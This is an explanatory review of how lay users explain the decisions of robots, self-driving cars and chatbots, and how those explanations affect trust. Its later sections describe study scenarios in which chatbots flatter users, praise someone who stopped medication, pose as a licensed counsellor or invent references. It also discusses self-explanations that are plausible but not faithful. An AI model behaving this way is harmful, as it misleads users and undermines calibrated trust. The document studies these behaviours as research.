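# How lay users explain the decisions of language models, and when their explanations mislead their trust

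## What kinds of answer do people give when asked why someone did something?

A folk explanation is an ordinary person's account of why someone or something behaved as it did. People often give such explanations for each other's behavior, such as that a colleague left early because her son was ill, or that a driver braked because he saw a cyclist. Chatbot users now also give them for the behavior of language models, the programs that write a chatbot's replies. A user who gets a surprising reply may assume the program had a good reason for it, or may blame the company that trained it. Some users ask the chatbot to explain its reply and believe what it says.

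Psychologists have classified the ways people explain human behaviour, and philosophers have developed a parallel account of how people predict machines. Both bear on trust, because how people explain an action affects what they expect next. If a colleague leaves work early, someone who thinks she left for her son's sake will expect her to stay until five tomorrow, but someone who thinks she is lazy won't.

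### From intention to explanation

In *Folk Theory of Mind*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2005) writes that people judge whether someone did something on purpose before they explain why. In the everyday sense, an act is intentional when the agent wanted some outcome, believed the act would lead to it, intended to act, had the skill to do so, and was aware of carrying out the intention while acting. People seldom check these five conditions one by one. They use quick cues, and the full set matters mainly when two people disagree about whether an act was deliberate.

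When people judge a behaviour unintentional, they give a cause explanation, which names something that brought the behaviour about without a decision. Causes are easy to confuse with reasons because a cause can also be a mental state. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, show the difference with a student called Anne, who studies all night "because she wanted to do well" and is later nervous about her results "because she wanted to do well". Her wish was her reason for studying, since she chose to study in light of it, but it was only a cause of her nervousness, which she didn't choose and may not even have connected with the wish. Malle found that, across 20 behaviours, ratings of how intentional each one was predicted whether people explained it by causes or by reasons, with a correlation of at least 0.90.

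When people judge an act intentional, they explain it in one of three ways. The most common by far is the reason explanation, which cites the beliefs, desires or valuings the agent acted on (a valuing is a liking or dislike for the act itself). Reasons make up about 80% of explanations of intentional acts. A speaker who gives a reason assumes that the agent had it in mind and that the act was sensible given that reason. "She rushed off because she thought she was late" explains the rushing even if she had plenty of time, because she acted on her belief. Malle and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room, though she had no idea that he had helped. Listeners use the assumption that the act was sensible to fill gaps, so nobody needs to add that the woman who rushed off wanted to be on time.

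A causal-history explanation cites what lay behind the agent's reasons. For example, someone might say that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy, or because her whole family is apolitical. The speaker doesn't imagine Kim thinking "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote". These explanations can also cite upbringing, culture, past behaviour or bodily state, and only about a fifth cite character traits. The agent may not know about any of these factors, and they need not make the act look sensible.

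In the remaining mode, the enabling factor, the speaker takes the agent's motive for granted and explains how the act could succeed, as in "She made her free throws because she had practised all week." In a study that Malle reports, 95% of people's explanations for difficult feats were enabling factors when the question was "How was this possible?", compared with 10% when it was "For what reason?"

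Whether people give reasons or causal histories depends largely on what they know. If Phil washes the dishes after a party, a friend who knows his plans can say that he wanted a clean kitchen in the morning. An acquaintance who knows only what Phil is generally like says that he is a neurotic cleaner. People explaining themselves differ from people explaining others in the same way. Malle and colleagues had 139 students recall the last time they had tried to explain their own behaviour and someone else's. For their own intentional acts, the students gave on average 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories. For other people's, they gave 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories. A chatbot's user is always explaining another's behaviour, and has only general ideas about computers and the firms that sell them, with no view of how the reply came about. On this evidence alone, one might guess that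 users would talk mostly about training and makers, though this extends a finding about people to machines.

Motives also affect which explanation people give. A racquetball player who hits an opponent tends to say "I didn't see you", which makes the hit seem like an accident rather than an offence. Speakers who want someone to look rational cite more reasons, especially beliefs, and those who want to play down responsibility prefer causal histories. A company might likewise find it convenient to blame "a glitch" for its chatbot's bad advice.

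### Stances, mechanisms and purposes

Malle's modes classify the answers people give. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do next, using the example of someone playing chess against a computer.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle for a chess computer, but there are far too many variables, so in practice people use it only for breakdowns, as when a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in. Someone taking the design stance predicts from what the system was built to do, assuming each part works. A player who knew the program could work out the next move by following its instructions, and would be wrong only if the machine malfunctioned. Someone taking the intentional stance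 ascribes goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information (where the pieces stand) to the machine, and expects it to make the most rational move given both. This is the riskiest of the three stances, because the prediction can fail if the machine malfunctions, if its design is poor, or if the player is wrong about its goals or information. But Dennett thought it was a human player's best hope, since by 1971 the top chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

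Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. The choice of stance is practical, and one person can switch: intentional as the computer's opponent, design when rewriting its program, physical when repairing it. (Whether the intentional stance pays off for language models is a dispute of its own.)

A simpler, two-way division comes from psychology. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* separates mechanistic explanations, which refer to parts and immediate causes, from functional ones, which refer to purposes and goals. Someone could say that an alarm clock beeps because a circuit closes, or that it beeps to wake its owner. Similarly, they could say that a professor gives a surprise quiz because she sees that her students come to class unprepared, or that she gives it to make them learn the material. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld treat functional explanations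 as shorthand for earlier causes. The learning comes after the quiz, but the professor's desire that her students learn and her belief that a quiz would help come before it.

Up to a point the three schemes line up. Reason explanations go with the intentional stance, mechanistic explanations with the physical stance, and functional explanations of artefacts with the design stance. Beyond that the match is poor, in ways that cause trouble once the subject is a chatbot:

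- "Functional" covers both the alarm clock and the professor, and Dennett puts these under different stances.
- The *mechanistic* explanation of the quiz, that the professor saw her students were unprepared, is a belief reason in Malle's terms.
- Causal histories have no stance of their own. Kim's laziness works on her without any reasoning, but what it explains is still an intentional act.
- Taking a stance doesn't commit anyone to an explanation. A player can think "it wants my queen" throughout a game and afterwards deny that the computer wanted anything.

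Remarks about a chatbot's makers are the hardest to classify. "The company built it to keep me subscribed" is a design explanation of the chatbot, but it is also a causal history of any reasons we attribute to the chatbot, and a reason explanation of what the company did. A looser term for what lies behind such remarks is the user's construal, meaning the kind of thing the user takes the model's behaviour to be, such as an act done for a reason, the working of a mechanism, or a design serving its makers' ends.

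Construals matter because they change what people expect. In an example Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld borrow from William James, Romeo moves towards Juliet as iron filings move towards a magnet, but if a wall is built in between, the filings stay pressed against it while Romeo climbs over. Someone who explains a movement by its goal expects the goal to stay the same when the route changes. Explaining the movement by its mechanism gives no reason to expect that. *Explanation and inference* (Lombrozo and Gwynne, 2014) provides some experimental support for this kind of link. In two experiments on unfamiliar species and artefacts, all participants received the same facts about how a property came about and what it was for. Those who explained the property by its function were more likely to expect it in other things that shared the function. The corresponding effect for mechanistic explanations was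 weaker.

### Why this rather than that

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, Miller (2018) puts most weight on the finding that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another that they had expected. Miller uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, calling what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil.

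People often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind, but the right answer depends on it. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean rather than leave it shut, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael open it. "Because she was hot" answers the question if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Contrast also makes explaining easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", one need only mention the six legs, not the eyes and wings.

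Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber don't think every why-question has a foil. In their view, people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions mostly when something unexpected has happened. They divide contrastive questions into those that compare two properties of one thing, two things, or one thing at two times. Miller also draws on Dennett's point that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?" Only "how come?" makes sense for the roundness of planets, which has no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. When a user asks why a chatbot did something, it is often unclear which of the two they mean.

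### One piece of advice, explained several ways

This theory first dealt with how people explain other people, animals and simple artefacts. Researchers have since found that people explain newer machines in much the same way. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite evidence that people explain robots with the concepts they use for humans, and *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) describes the same for self-driving cars. Understanding what the different explanations mean for a chatbot first requires a rough idea of what happens inside it.

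A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing. The program predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. Further training, on example answers and on scores for good and bad replies, makes it behave like an assistant. When a user sends a message, or prompt, the model receives it together with the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the company. The model uses all this text to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Many models first produce step-by-step reasoning, which becomes part of the text from which the final answer follows. The user may see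 this reasoning in full, as a summary, or not at all.

Suppose a user with some savings and a job that might move to another city pastes a mortgage offer into a chatbot and asks whether to rent or buy. The chatbot advises renting. The table explains this advice in each of Malle's modes, with reasons split into their three types, and shows what the user should expect next time if they believe each explanation.

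| Mode | The user's explanation | What the user would expect next time |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "It slipped up and misread the price." | With the price typed clearly, the advice may well be the opposite. |
| Reason (belief) | "It thought I'd be moving in two years." | If the job becomes permanent, the chatbot will lean towards buying. |
| Reason (desire) | "It wanted to protect my savings." | It will also be careful about shares, or a loan to a cousin. |
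| Reason (valuing) | "It just likes renting better." | It will recommend renting to nearly anyone. |
| Causal history | "It learned from articles written after a housing crash." | It will lean towards renting for other users too, whatever their plans. |
| Enabling factor | "It could work that out because I gave it the mortgage offer." | It will do as well with other figures, and worse without any. |

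More than one of these explanations can be true at once, as with people. A man may work fourteen hours a day because a project is due and also because he is driven to achieve. But a user who settles on one explanation will act on it. Suppose the job becomes permanent, the user asks again, and the chatbot's answer is still "rent". If the user holds the belief explanation, something has gone wrong, and the user has reason to examine the advice more closely. A user who blames the articles about the crash expected this answer, and had probably discounted the first one too.

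Dennett's stances also lead to different expectations. A user who takes the intentional stance expects the model to recommend what a sensible adviser with the same facts would. A user who takes the design stance might reason that the company built a cautious product, and expect warnings and a suggestion to see a professional on any question about money. The physical stance is useful here mainly for predicting outages. Explanations by function and by mechanism lead to different expectations about what happens when the user rewords the question. If the advice serves to protect the user's savings, it should stay the same, but if it resulted from a stray phrase in the prompt shifting the probabilities, rewording could change it.

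The right kind of answer also depends on the foil, which is the alternative the user has in mind. "Why rent rather than buy?" can be answered with a reason for renting. The answer to "Why did it tell me to rent when it told my sister to buy?" lies in the differences between the two prompts. For "Why rent today, when it said buy yesterday?", the best answer may be that the model chooses its words partly by chance, or that it has been updated. A user who asks the last question and gets an answer to the first learns very little, however sensible the answer sounds.

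### Plausible, faithful, trusted

The user can also ask the chatbot, which might reply that renting is better because the job may move. The model generates this self-explanation, meaning the reasons it gives for its own answer or action, by the same word-by-word process as the advice. A self-explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. If the chatbot would have recommended renting even to someone certain to stay for twenty years, its explanation is plausible, because a possible move is a good reason to rent, but it isn't faithful, because the possible move didn't affect the recommendation.

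Miller makes a related distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but need not describe how it was reached. Miller also notes that the two parties to an explanation can have different goals. A user may want to understand a decision while the system's purpose is to win trust, and a convincing but less likely explanation could serve that purpose better than the true one. Whether an explanation is convincing or true does not determine whether the advice is good. Renting may be the right choice even if the stated reason played no part in the answer, and a faithful explanation can describe a bad mistake.

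How much people say they trust a chatbot can differ from how much they rely on it. Reliance means acting on a model's answer, and researchers measure it by whether a person adopts the answer. A user may call chatbots untrustworthy and still give up their flat on a chatbot's advice. Reliance should depend on whether the answer is correct. Trust is miscalibrated when people accept wrong answers (over-reliance) or reject right ones (under-reliance). Experimenters need questions with known answers to count these errors. Rent-or-buy decisions are hard to score because it may take years to learn which choice was right, if anyone ever does.

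## Do people explain machines as they explain people?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from studies of robots and self-driving cars. These machines suit experiments because they can do some tasks, such as mopping a floor, much as people do. A researcher can keep the act the same, change who performs it, and see whether people's explanations change.

### The same act by a person and a robot

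In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 Swedish-speaking university students eight kitchen scenes featuring a character called Ellis. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The scenes included Ellis mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked the dinner. The students rated on a seven-point scale how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was. They also rated the plausibility of seven explanations for it, including a conscious goal, a personality trait and an uncontrollable event.

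On average, the students found the robot's behaviour as intentional as the person's (4.16 against 4.14). They thought the robot had somewhat less control over what it did (4.08 against 4.61), especially over lying and being happy. Only 12 of the comparisons between explanations, about a fifth, showed a significant difference, and nine of those 12 concerned goals or personality. The students found personality a less plausible explanation for the robot's behaviour than for the person's in all eight scenes, significantly so in five. Some of this difference may be due to wording, since the Swedish term was close to "personality trait", and a student might not accept that a robot has a personality but still accept that it has stable tendencies.

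The students were slightly more likely to suspect the robot than the person of causing a mishap on purpose. They rated a conscious goal 2.3 as an explanation for the robot burning a cake and 1.4 for the person doing so. The paper's results section describes the robot's bad behaviours as mostly less intentional than the person's, but its discussion describes them as more intentional. The averages support the discussion. Overall intentionality was equal for the two, and the students rated good behaviours as more intentional in the person (5.40 against 5.00), so the bad ones must on average have seemed more intentional in the robot.

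Thellman and colleagues also read the students' high agreement as a sign of confidence. The students' agreement score for the robot's control over its behaviour was 0.88 out of 1, but that score measures the reliability of an average over 43 people, which can be high even when individuals differ a lot. The equivalent score for agreement between one student and another is about 0.15.

A bigger limit is that the questionnaire didn't offer "because someone programmed it to" as an answer. Its seven explanations came from a psychological model of how people explain each other's behavior. So the study shows that students accept such explanations for a robot when offered them, but not that they would think of them unprompted.

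Free explanations avoid this problem. *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (De Graaf and Malle, 2019) compared how people explain the behavior of robots and humans. Miller reports that De Graaf and Malle had argued in 2017 that people give machines human-like traits and will therefore expect explanations in the framework they use for humans. Testing this takes some care, because if people think a robot dropped a tray by accident and a waiter did it on purpose, they will explain the two events differently for that reason alone.

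De Graaf and Malle therefore also asked people to rate how intentional, surprising and desirable a range of behaviours were, with each participant judging either humans or robots. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), which reuses their material, describes one set of behaviours that people judged similarly for humans and robots, and another that they judged differently. Only the first set allows a fair comparison of explanations.

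In Thellman and de Graaf's summary, people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use to explain humans. Besides Malle's modes and types of reason, these tools include the choice of whether to name a mental state. "It stopped because it thought a child was in the road" names one. "It stopped because a child was in the road" does not, though as a reason explanation it still assumes that the robot had registered the child. A count of words like "thought" and "wanted" would miss the second sentence.

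People can use the same tools of explanation at different rates. Malle's students, for example, gave more reasons for their own acts than for other people's. Some mental words also seem to suit robots better than others. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations referred to perceiving, wanting or thinking, and very few to feeling or choosing. Only two explanations explicitly mentioned what the robot might have done instead, although Miller's survey strongly emphasizes such alternatives.

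### A blue car with a destination

In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*, Balint Gyevnar and colleagues studied how people explain the behavior of a machine with no face. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, in which a blue car did things like brake sharply when a ball rolled into the road. Fifty-four people in the United States each watched seven of them. The researchers told half the participants that the blue car was self-driving and called it just a "car" to the other half.

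After each animation, the participants wrote answers to four prompts. They described what the car did and explained why it took these actions over different ones "to reach its goal" (the purpose prompt), how the scene had influenced the car (the mechanism prompt), and what changes to the scene would make it act differently (the counterfactual prompt). Another 382 people then rated the 986 usable answers to the last three prompts.

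Participants mentioned purposes even when nobody had asked for them. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained a phrase such as "to let" or "in order to". This count may overstate how often people gave purposes, since the list of phrases included "have to", which does not always express a purpose. Participants who gave purposes did not stop describing mechanisms. Raters found at least two modes in 73% of the answers they read. For example, one participant wrote that the car saw the crossing, slowed down, and stopped for the pedestrians to cross.

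Raters scored answers to the purpose and mechanism prompts about equally, and both slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual prompt (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). This was somewhat surprising, because earlier experiments with very simple systems had favoured counterfactuals. In one by Celar and Byrne, an algorithm judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied to hear that three drinks would have kept the person under the limit than that five drinks had put them over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people see a system as complex as a self-driving car as an agent, and so want to hear about its goals. Another possible explanation is that the counterfactual prompt didn't ask why the car acted as it did, yet raters judged the answers as explanations of its actions.

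The best predictor of a high rating was how much raters thought an answer dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever prompt had produced it. Gyevnar and colleagues checked this by removing one predictor at a time from a statistical model of the ratings and measuring how much worse it fitted. The model scored 14,262 without this perceived purpose, 14,139 without mentions of the road layout or traffic laws, and 14,108 without mentions of other road users, where a lower score means a better fit. Perceived purpose also best predicted whether raters felt that an explanation let them judge when to trust the car. The study did not test whether these raters could predict the car's behaviour any better, and the researchers list this as an open question.

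Telling the writers that the car drove itself made no detectable difference to how purposeful or how good their answers seemed. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people have "no qualms" about giving such vehicles beliefs, desires and intentions. But the researchers told every writer where the blue car was heading, and the purpose prompt mentioned a goal, so the study supplied a purpose to writers in both groups. The questions to the raters also all referred to a "self-driving car", whichever label the writer had seen. The result is therefore evidence of what people write under the two labels, but it gives little evidence of how readers would judge the same explanations of a human driver.

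People seem to treat machines as less human when predicting their behaviour than when explaining it. According to *Concepts about the capabilities of computers and robots* (2008), people expect humans to act on goals and categories, and machines to act more on locations and surface features. Suppose an arm has twice reached left to pick up a cup, and the cup then swaps places with a bowl on the right. A person who wanted the cup would now reach right, but people who see the arm as a mechanism might expect it to reach left again. In these experiments people treated robots much like computers, unless the researchers asked them to attend closely to behaviour that looked intentional. A question like "Why did Ellis burn the cake?" may have the same effect as that request. If so, experiments that ask for explanations will find people thinking of machines in more human terms than they do unprompted.

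### What does a mental word commit the speaker to?

Gyevnar and colleagues allow that their participants may have found it convenient to reason as if the car had mental states without believing that it did, much as people say "my laptop won't talk to the printer". Thellman and colleagues make a similar point with a Donald Duck cartoon. Viewers can understand that Donald is angry with the chipmunks who are stealing his pancakes without believing that he exists.

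Much research on robots therefore follows Dennett in treating talk of beliefs as a tool for prediction, whether or not the beliefs are real. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, thinks this is hasty. Researchers usually conclude that John attributes a belief to a robot because he says "The robot believes that this is an apple", or ticks that sentence on a questionnaire. But the attribution can't consist in saying the sentence, since people attribute beliefs without saying anything. Nor can it consist in a gesture or a reaction time. A person can also say or tick the sentence without meaning it literally, and this second problem matters more for the experiments on Ellis and the blue car.

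Datteri argues that attributing a mental state to a robot is hard to separate from holding a belief about the robot. Someone who really attributes to a robot the belief that an object is an apple takes some view of whether the robot has that belief. This makes it hard to claim that people attribute mental states while staying neutral on whether those states are real. Datteri lists several positions an ordinary person might hold. A realist thinks the robot really has beliefs, an eliminativist thinks it has none, and an agnostic has no opinion. A reductionist thinks that something non-mental, such as a state of the software, makes "it believes" true. A fictionalist thinks the beliefs exist only within a story. Datteri treats instrumentalism separately, because an instrumentalist decides to talk of beliefs in order to make predictions, much as one can accept a premise for the sake of argument.

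Thellman and Ziemke, whom Datteri quotes, reply that they know of no evidence that people's views on whether a robot's mental states are real affect how well they predict its behavior. If a realist and an instrumentalist make the same predictions, a robot's designer can ignore the difference between them. Datteri answers that the lack of evidence is a reason to look for it. Datteri also suggests, without offering data, that a robot will seem more human-like to someone who thinks its beliefs are as real as a person's.

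Thellman and Ziemke may well be right about predicting a machine's next move, but their reply covers trust less well. People who say "it thinks" as shorthand can drop the phrase as soon as it stops being useful, while those who mean it literally may keep defending the machine after a mistake by saying it must have misunderstood the question. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it.

### Robots as characters

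People know that a social robot is a machine, yet they greet it and answer its questions. To explain this, the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer propose in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023) that people treat the robot as the depiction of a character, as they do a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. The audience at a puppet show sees cloth and wood, takes them as a puppet of a wolf, and follows what the wolf does. A robot likewise has three layers: the machinery, the machinery seen as a depiction, and the character it depicts. On this account, "Ellis is happy to be in the kitchen" can be true of the character and false of the machinery, and a student can rate it without being confused.

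This explains fairly well how someone can chat with a robot and then switch it off without regret. It fits other findings less well. If Thellman's students had judged only the character, we might expect them to rate the robot Ellis as having as much control over lying as the human Ellis. They rated the robot as having considerably less, which suggests that some of them were also judging the machine, although a character can itself be a robot.

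In *The now and future of social robots as depictions* (2023), Malle and Xuan Zhao reply to Clark and Fischer by separating the claim that robots are only depictions from the claim that people take them to be depictions. Robots could be only depictions even if some people don't take them that way, since those people may not notice that the character is only a character. Both claims could also become less accurate as robots gain abilities.

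Another limit is that Clark and Fischer wrote about *social* robots. People also gave purposes to the blue car, which was seen from above and didn't depict anybody, so pretence can't fully explain why people describe machines in mental terms.

### Telling belief, shorthand and pretence apart

Someone who says a car "wanted to avoid the pedestrians" may sincerely believe it, may be using shorthand for "it brakes when its sensors detect people", or may be playing a game of make-believe. The table lists some tests on which people with these three attitudes should respond differently. The entries are predictions based on what each attitude involves, and none of the robot and car experiments has run the full set of tests.

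| Test | Sincere belief | Shorthand | Pretence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Do you mean it really wanted that?" | Says yes. | Rephrases in terms of sensors or programming. | Steps out of the game: "Well, it's only a robot." |
| Offer a mechanical explanation that is just as short | Still thinks the mental one is true. | Is happy with either. | Keeps the mental one while the game lasts. |
| Ask whether the robot would mind being switched off | Treats it as a real question. | Finds it beside the point. | Answers in character. |
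| Offer money for predicting the robot's next move | Relies on what it wants. | Relies on what it "wants" if that has worked before. | Forgets the character and thinks about the machine. |

Asking people directly what they believe is the easiest test to run and probably the worst. People may deny a belief because it sounds silly, or may never have thought about it until a researcher asked. Having them bet money is a better way to expose pretence, but it can't distinguish people who hold the belief from people who use it as a good shorthand, because both should place the same bet. To tell them apart, researchers need questions that go beyond prediction, such as the one about switching the robot off. One person may also hold different attitudes on different days.

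Thellman and de Graaf's experiment measured both how people explained a robot's behaviour and how they treated the robot. In an online survey, 155 people watched a video in which a human tried to trick a humanoid robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to another while Pepper looked away. Of these viewers, 19% explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the human was deceiving it. This is a belief about someone else's mind, which Thellman and de Graaf think robots arguably can't form. These viewers were less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from the robot in a bargaining task.

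So the attribution was associated with a difference in how people dealt with the robot. It is hard to conclude more, because the viewers chose their own explanations, and those who saw suspicion in Pepper may already have been more wary of unfair offers. Someone who was only playing along could also have turned down the offers.

### When the machine gives its own reasons

Neither Ellis nor the blue car explained its own behavior, so any mental words, such as "thought", came from the observers or a researcher. A chatbot can supply these words itself. If it writes "I thought you'd prefer to rent" and the user later tells a friend that it thought she'd prefer to rent, she may be repeating its words. Her remark is therefore weaker evidence of how she sees the chatbot than the same remark about a silent car would be.

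Researchers can study this effect by changing only the explanation. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) have built a platform on which a simulated non-humanoid robot carries out a task while a language model explains its behaviour in terms of mental states, purposes or mechanisms. Since the behaviour stays the same, any difference in how people see the robot should come from the explanation.

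This also gives the machine's makers a choice that they didn't have with Ellis. Thellman and de Graaf recommend that robots explain their intentional actions by beliefs and desires, and their accidents by causes, because people already understand such explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after a crash, a company could draw attention away from the car's designers by reporting what the car "wanted" to do. Their raters also favoured explanations that mentioned goals, although these were only other people's guesses about the blue car. Readers may be just as pleased with a purpose that a machine gives for its own actions, but their approval wouldn't show that the purpose is the right one.

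Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) set a stricter standard in *Explaining in Time*, requiring a robot's explanations to reflect how it actually makes decisions. Their robot would act on principles that it could also describe and use to justify its actions. A chatbot's explanation of itself may not meet this standard, even if it is convincing.

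## How do users explain what a language model has said?

A chatbot's replies can be false, flattering, irrelevant or surprisingly apt, and any of these may leave a user wondering why. De Graaf and Malle coded people's explanations of robots by mode, but none of the chatbot studies discussed below does the same for language models. Most of the researchers were studying something else, such as manipulation or privacy, and users' explanations came up incidentally. We can still sort the remarks they quote by mode, but counting them would mean little because each team asked different questions.

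### Persuasion or prediction

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about manipulative replies. Each participant read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents and compared an ordinary reply with a manipulative one for each. In one, the user has stopped taking their medication and feels they are on a spiritual path. The chatbot advises the user to see a doctor in the ordinary reply and praises the user's courage in the manipulative one.

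Participants explained such replies in three ways, though Shi and colleagues don't report how many people favoured each. Some took the flattering or authoritative replies as attempts to persuade them. To one, a slanted answer about an election seemed designed to "make me feel bad about one political party". Others thought the model was only predicting text. A third group agreed that the model has no inner states, but still described its replies in terms of care, desire or disappointment. They may have been using these words as shorthand, or talking about a character they knew to be fictional.

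The interview format probably encouraged talk of intentions. For every scenario, the interviewer first asked whether anything in the replies felt manipulative or deceptive, then defined the manipulation in that scenario for anyone who saw nothing wrong. Manipulation normally implies a manipulator with a goal, so participants who accepted the word already had part of an explanation based on intentions.

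Users also explained flattery differently depending on whether they noticed it. In one scenario, the chatbot makes a very generous guess at the user's IQ. A participant who rated her knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5 said she would "immediately assume that the AI is right" and that she was in the top 1–2%. She thought the chatbot gave a high figure because it had judged her correctly, which is a belief reason. Another participant called the system a "sycophant", attributing the same figure to a wish to please. Only 17 of the 34 participants found this reply manipulative.

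Shi and colleagues found in interviews that participants who recognised a manipulation preferred the manipulative reply only 18% of the time, and that those who saw a motive behind it often became angry or suspicious. These findings are mostly evidence against the researchers' suggestion that users who see an intention to persuade may lower their guard, as they might with a human.

### Sorting the remarks

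The table sorts some of these participants' remarks by kind of explanation. The remark about training comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT.

| Kind of explanation | What a user said | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own goal | It is "echoing your view so you stay engaged". | A chatbot that agreed with everything |
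| The makers' motives | Advertising is "part of the business model". | The prospect of promotions in replies |
| Training | ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". | Discussing whether ChatGPT explains how it reaches its answers |
| Mechanism | It may just be a "technical issue". | Strange behaviour that perhaps nobody intended |
| The user's prompt | Next time, ask for "just the facts, no extra promotion or flattery". | Replies with unwanted praise or product links |

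Some remarks fit more than one row. When a chatbot produced a list of dubious academic references, one participant said it was "hallucinating... making things up to look authoritative". The remark suggests both a fault ("hallucinating") and a goal ("to look authoritative"). The participant seems to have been undecided about whether the chatbot did this on purpose, or to have held both views.

The evidence is thinnest for explanations that cite the user's own prompt. Participants who planned to word their requests differently must have thought that wording affects replies, but they didn't say that their earlier wording had caused the problem. In the flattery scenario, six participants held the user responsible. Shi and colleagues quote one of them, who blamed users for blindly trusting the chatbot. This explains why flattery works on users, but not why the chatbot produced it.

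### The company behind the chatbot

Shi and colleagues also asked who was responsible for each manipulative reply, giving the model, the company or its developers, and the user as examples. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. For the dubious references, 13 named the model and 11 the company. Participants may have seen the false licence number as somebody's decision and the false references as more like a fault. Earlier research on deceptive websites found that users overwhelmingly blame the business, since somebody must have designed the misleading button.

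These answers are about blame, and people can blame a company without thinking it intended the reply, just as they can blame a dog's owner for a bite the owner never wanted. So the 22 participants who named the company may not all have believed it had a motive for inventing a counsellor.

Some users hardly separate the chatbot from its maker. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to go through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, and then to draw where their data went. They found four mental models, or pictures of how the system works. In the one they call "Representation", the chatbot stands for its parent company. These participants were explaining where data goes, rather than why a chatbot gave a particular answer. But if someone with this picture says "it wants my email address", they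 may well mean that the company wants it, and a researcher who coded the remark as a desire of the model could be misreading it.

Users who cite training don't need to attribute a motive to anyone. For example, one of Shi's participants thought that "the model itself might have bias". Such explanations can still lead users to overlook a decision by the makers. People sometimes call a chatbot "the average of the internet" to explain its bland prose, and Lin (2026) lists this as a misconception in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A trained model can continue a text in many ways, some of them far from average. The familiar cautious style comes partly from the company's standing instructions and from how much randomness the software allows when it picks words. A user who blames the training data for a dull answer may therefore give up too early, when a different prompt would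 have produced a livelier one.

### When the reply makes no sense

Errors and surprises call for explanation more than ordinary replies do. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) report that after nonsensical replies, people who had seen ChatGPT as soothing and polite came to see it as either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind. Someone who sees a hostile being can explain the reply by its motive, while someone who sees an alien may suspect that a mind is at work without knowing what it wants.

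This reaction varied with experience. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises a finding by Rapp and colleagues that people with a background in computer science, or who used language models heavily, took an unpredictable reply as an error and carried on. Novices took it as the model's own autonomous act and found it uncanny. In Malle's terms, the experienced users explained the reply by a cause, while the novices were left looking for a reason.

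Other evidence on expertise is weaker. Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between how participants rated their own knowledge of AI and how often they noticed manipulation. However, only six of the 34 participants rated their knowledge below the middle of the scale, so there were few novices to compare with the rest.

When a user points out an error, a chatbot may apologise. The apology itself suggests an explanation, that the error was a lapse by someone who could have done better. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT logs of 36 undergraduates, and found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of a student returning the following week. They think students find it rewarding to see a failed exchange repaired. It may also be that ChatGPT apologised mostly to students who argued with it, and that these students were more committed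 to begin with. Students who rewrote their prompts, presumably because they thought their wording was part of the problem, were more likely to stop using ChatGPT. The logs contain no direct evidence of how either group explained the errors.

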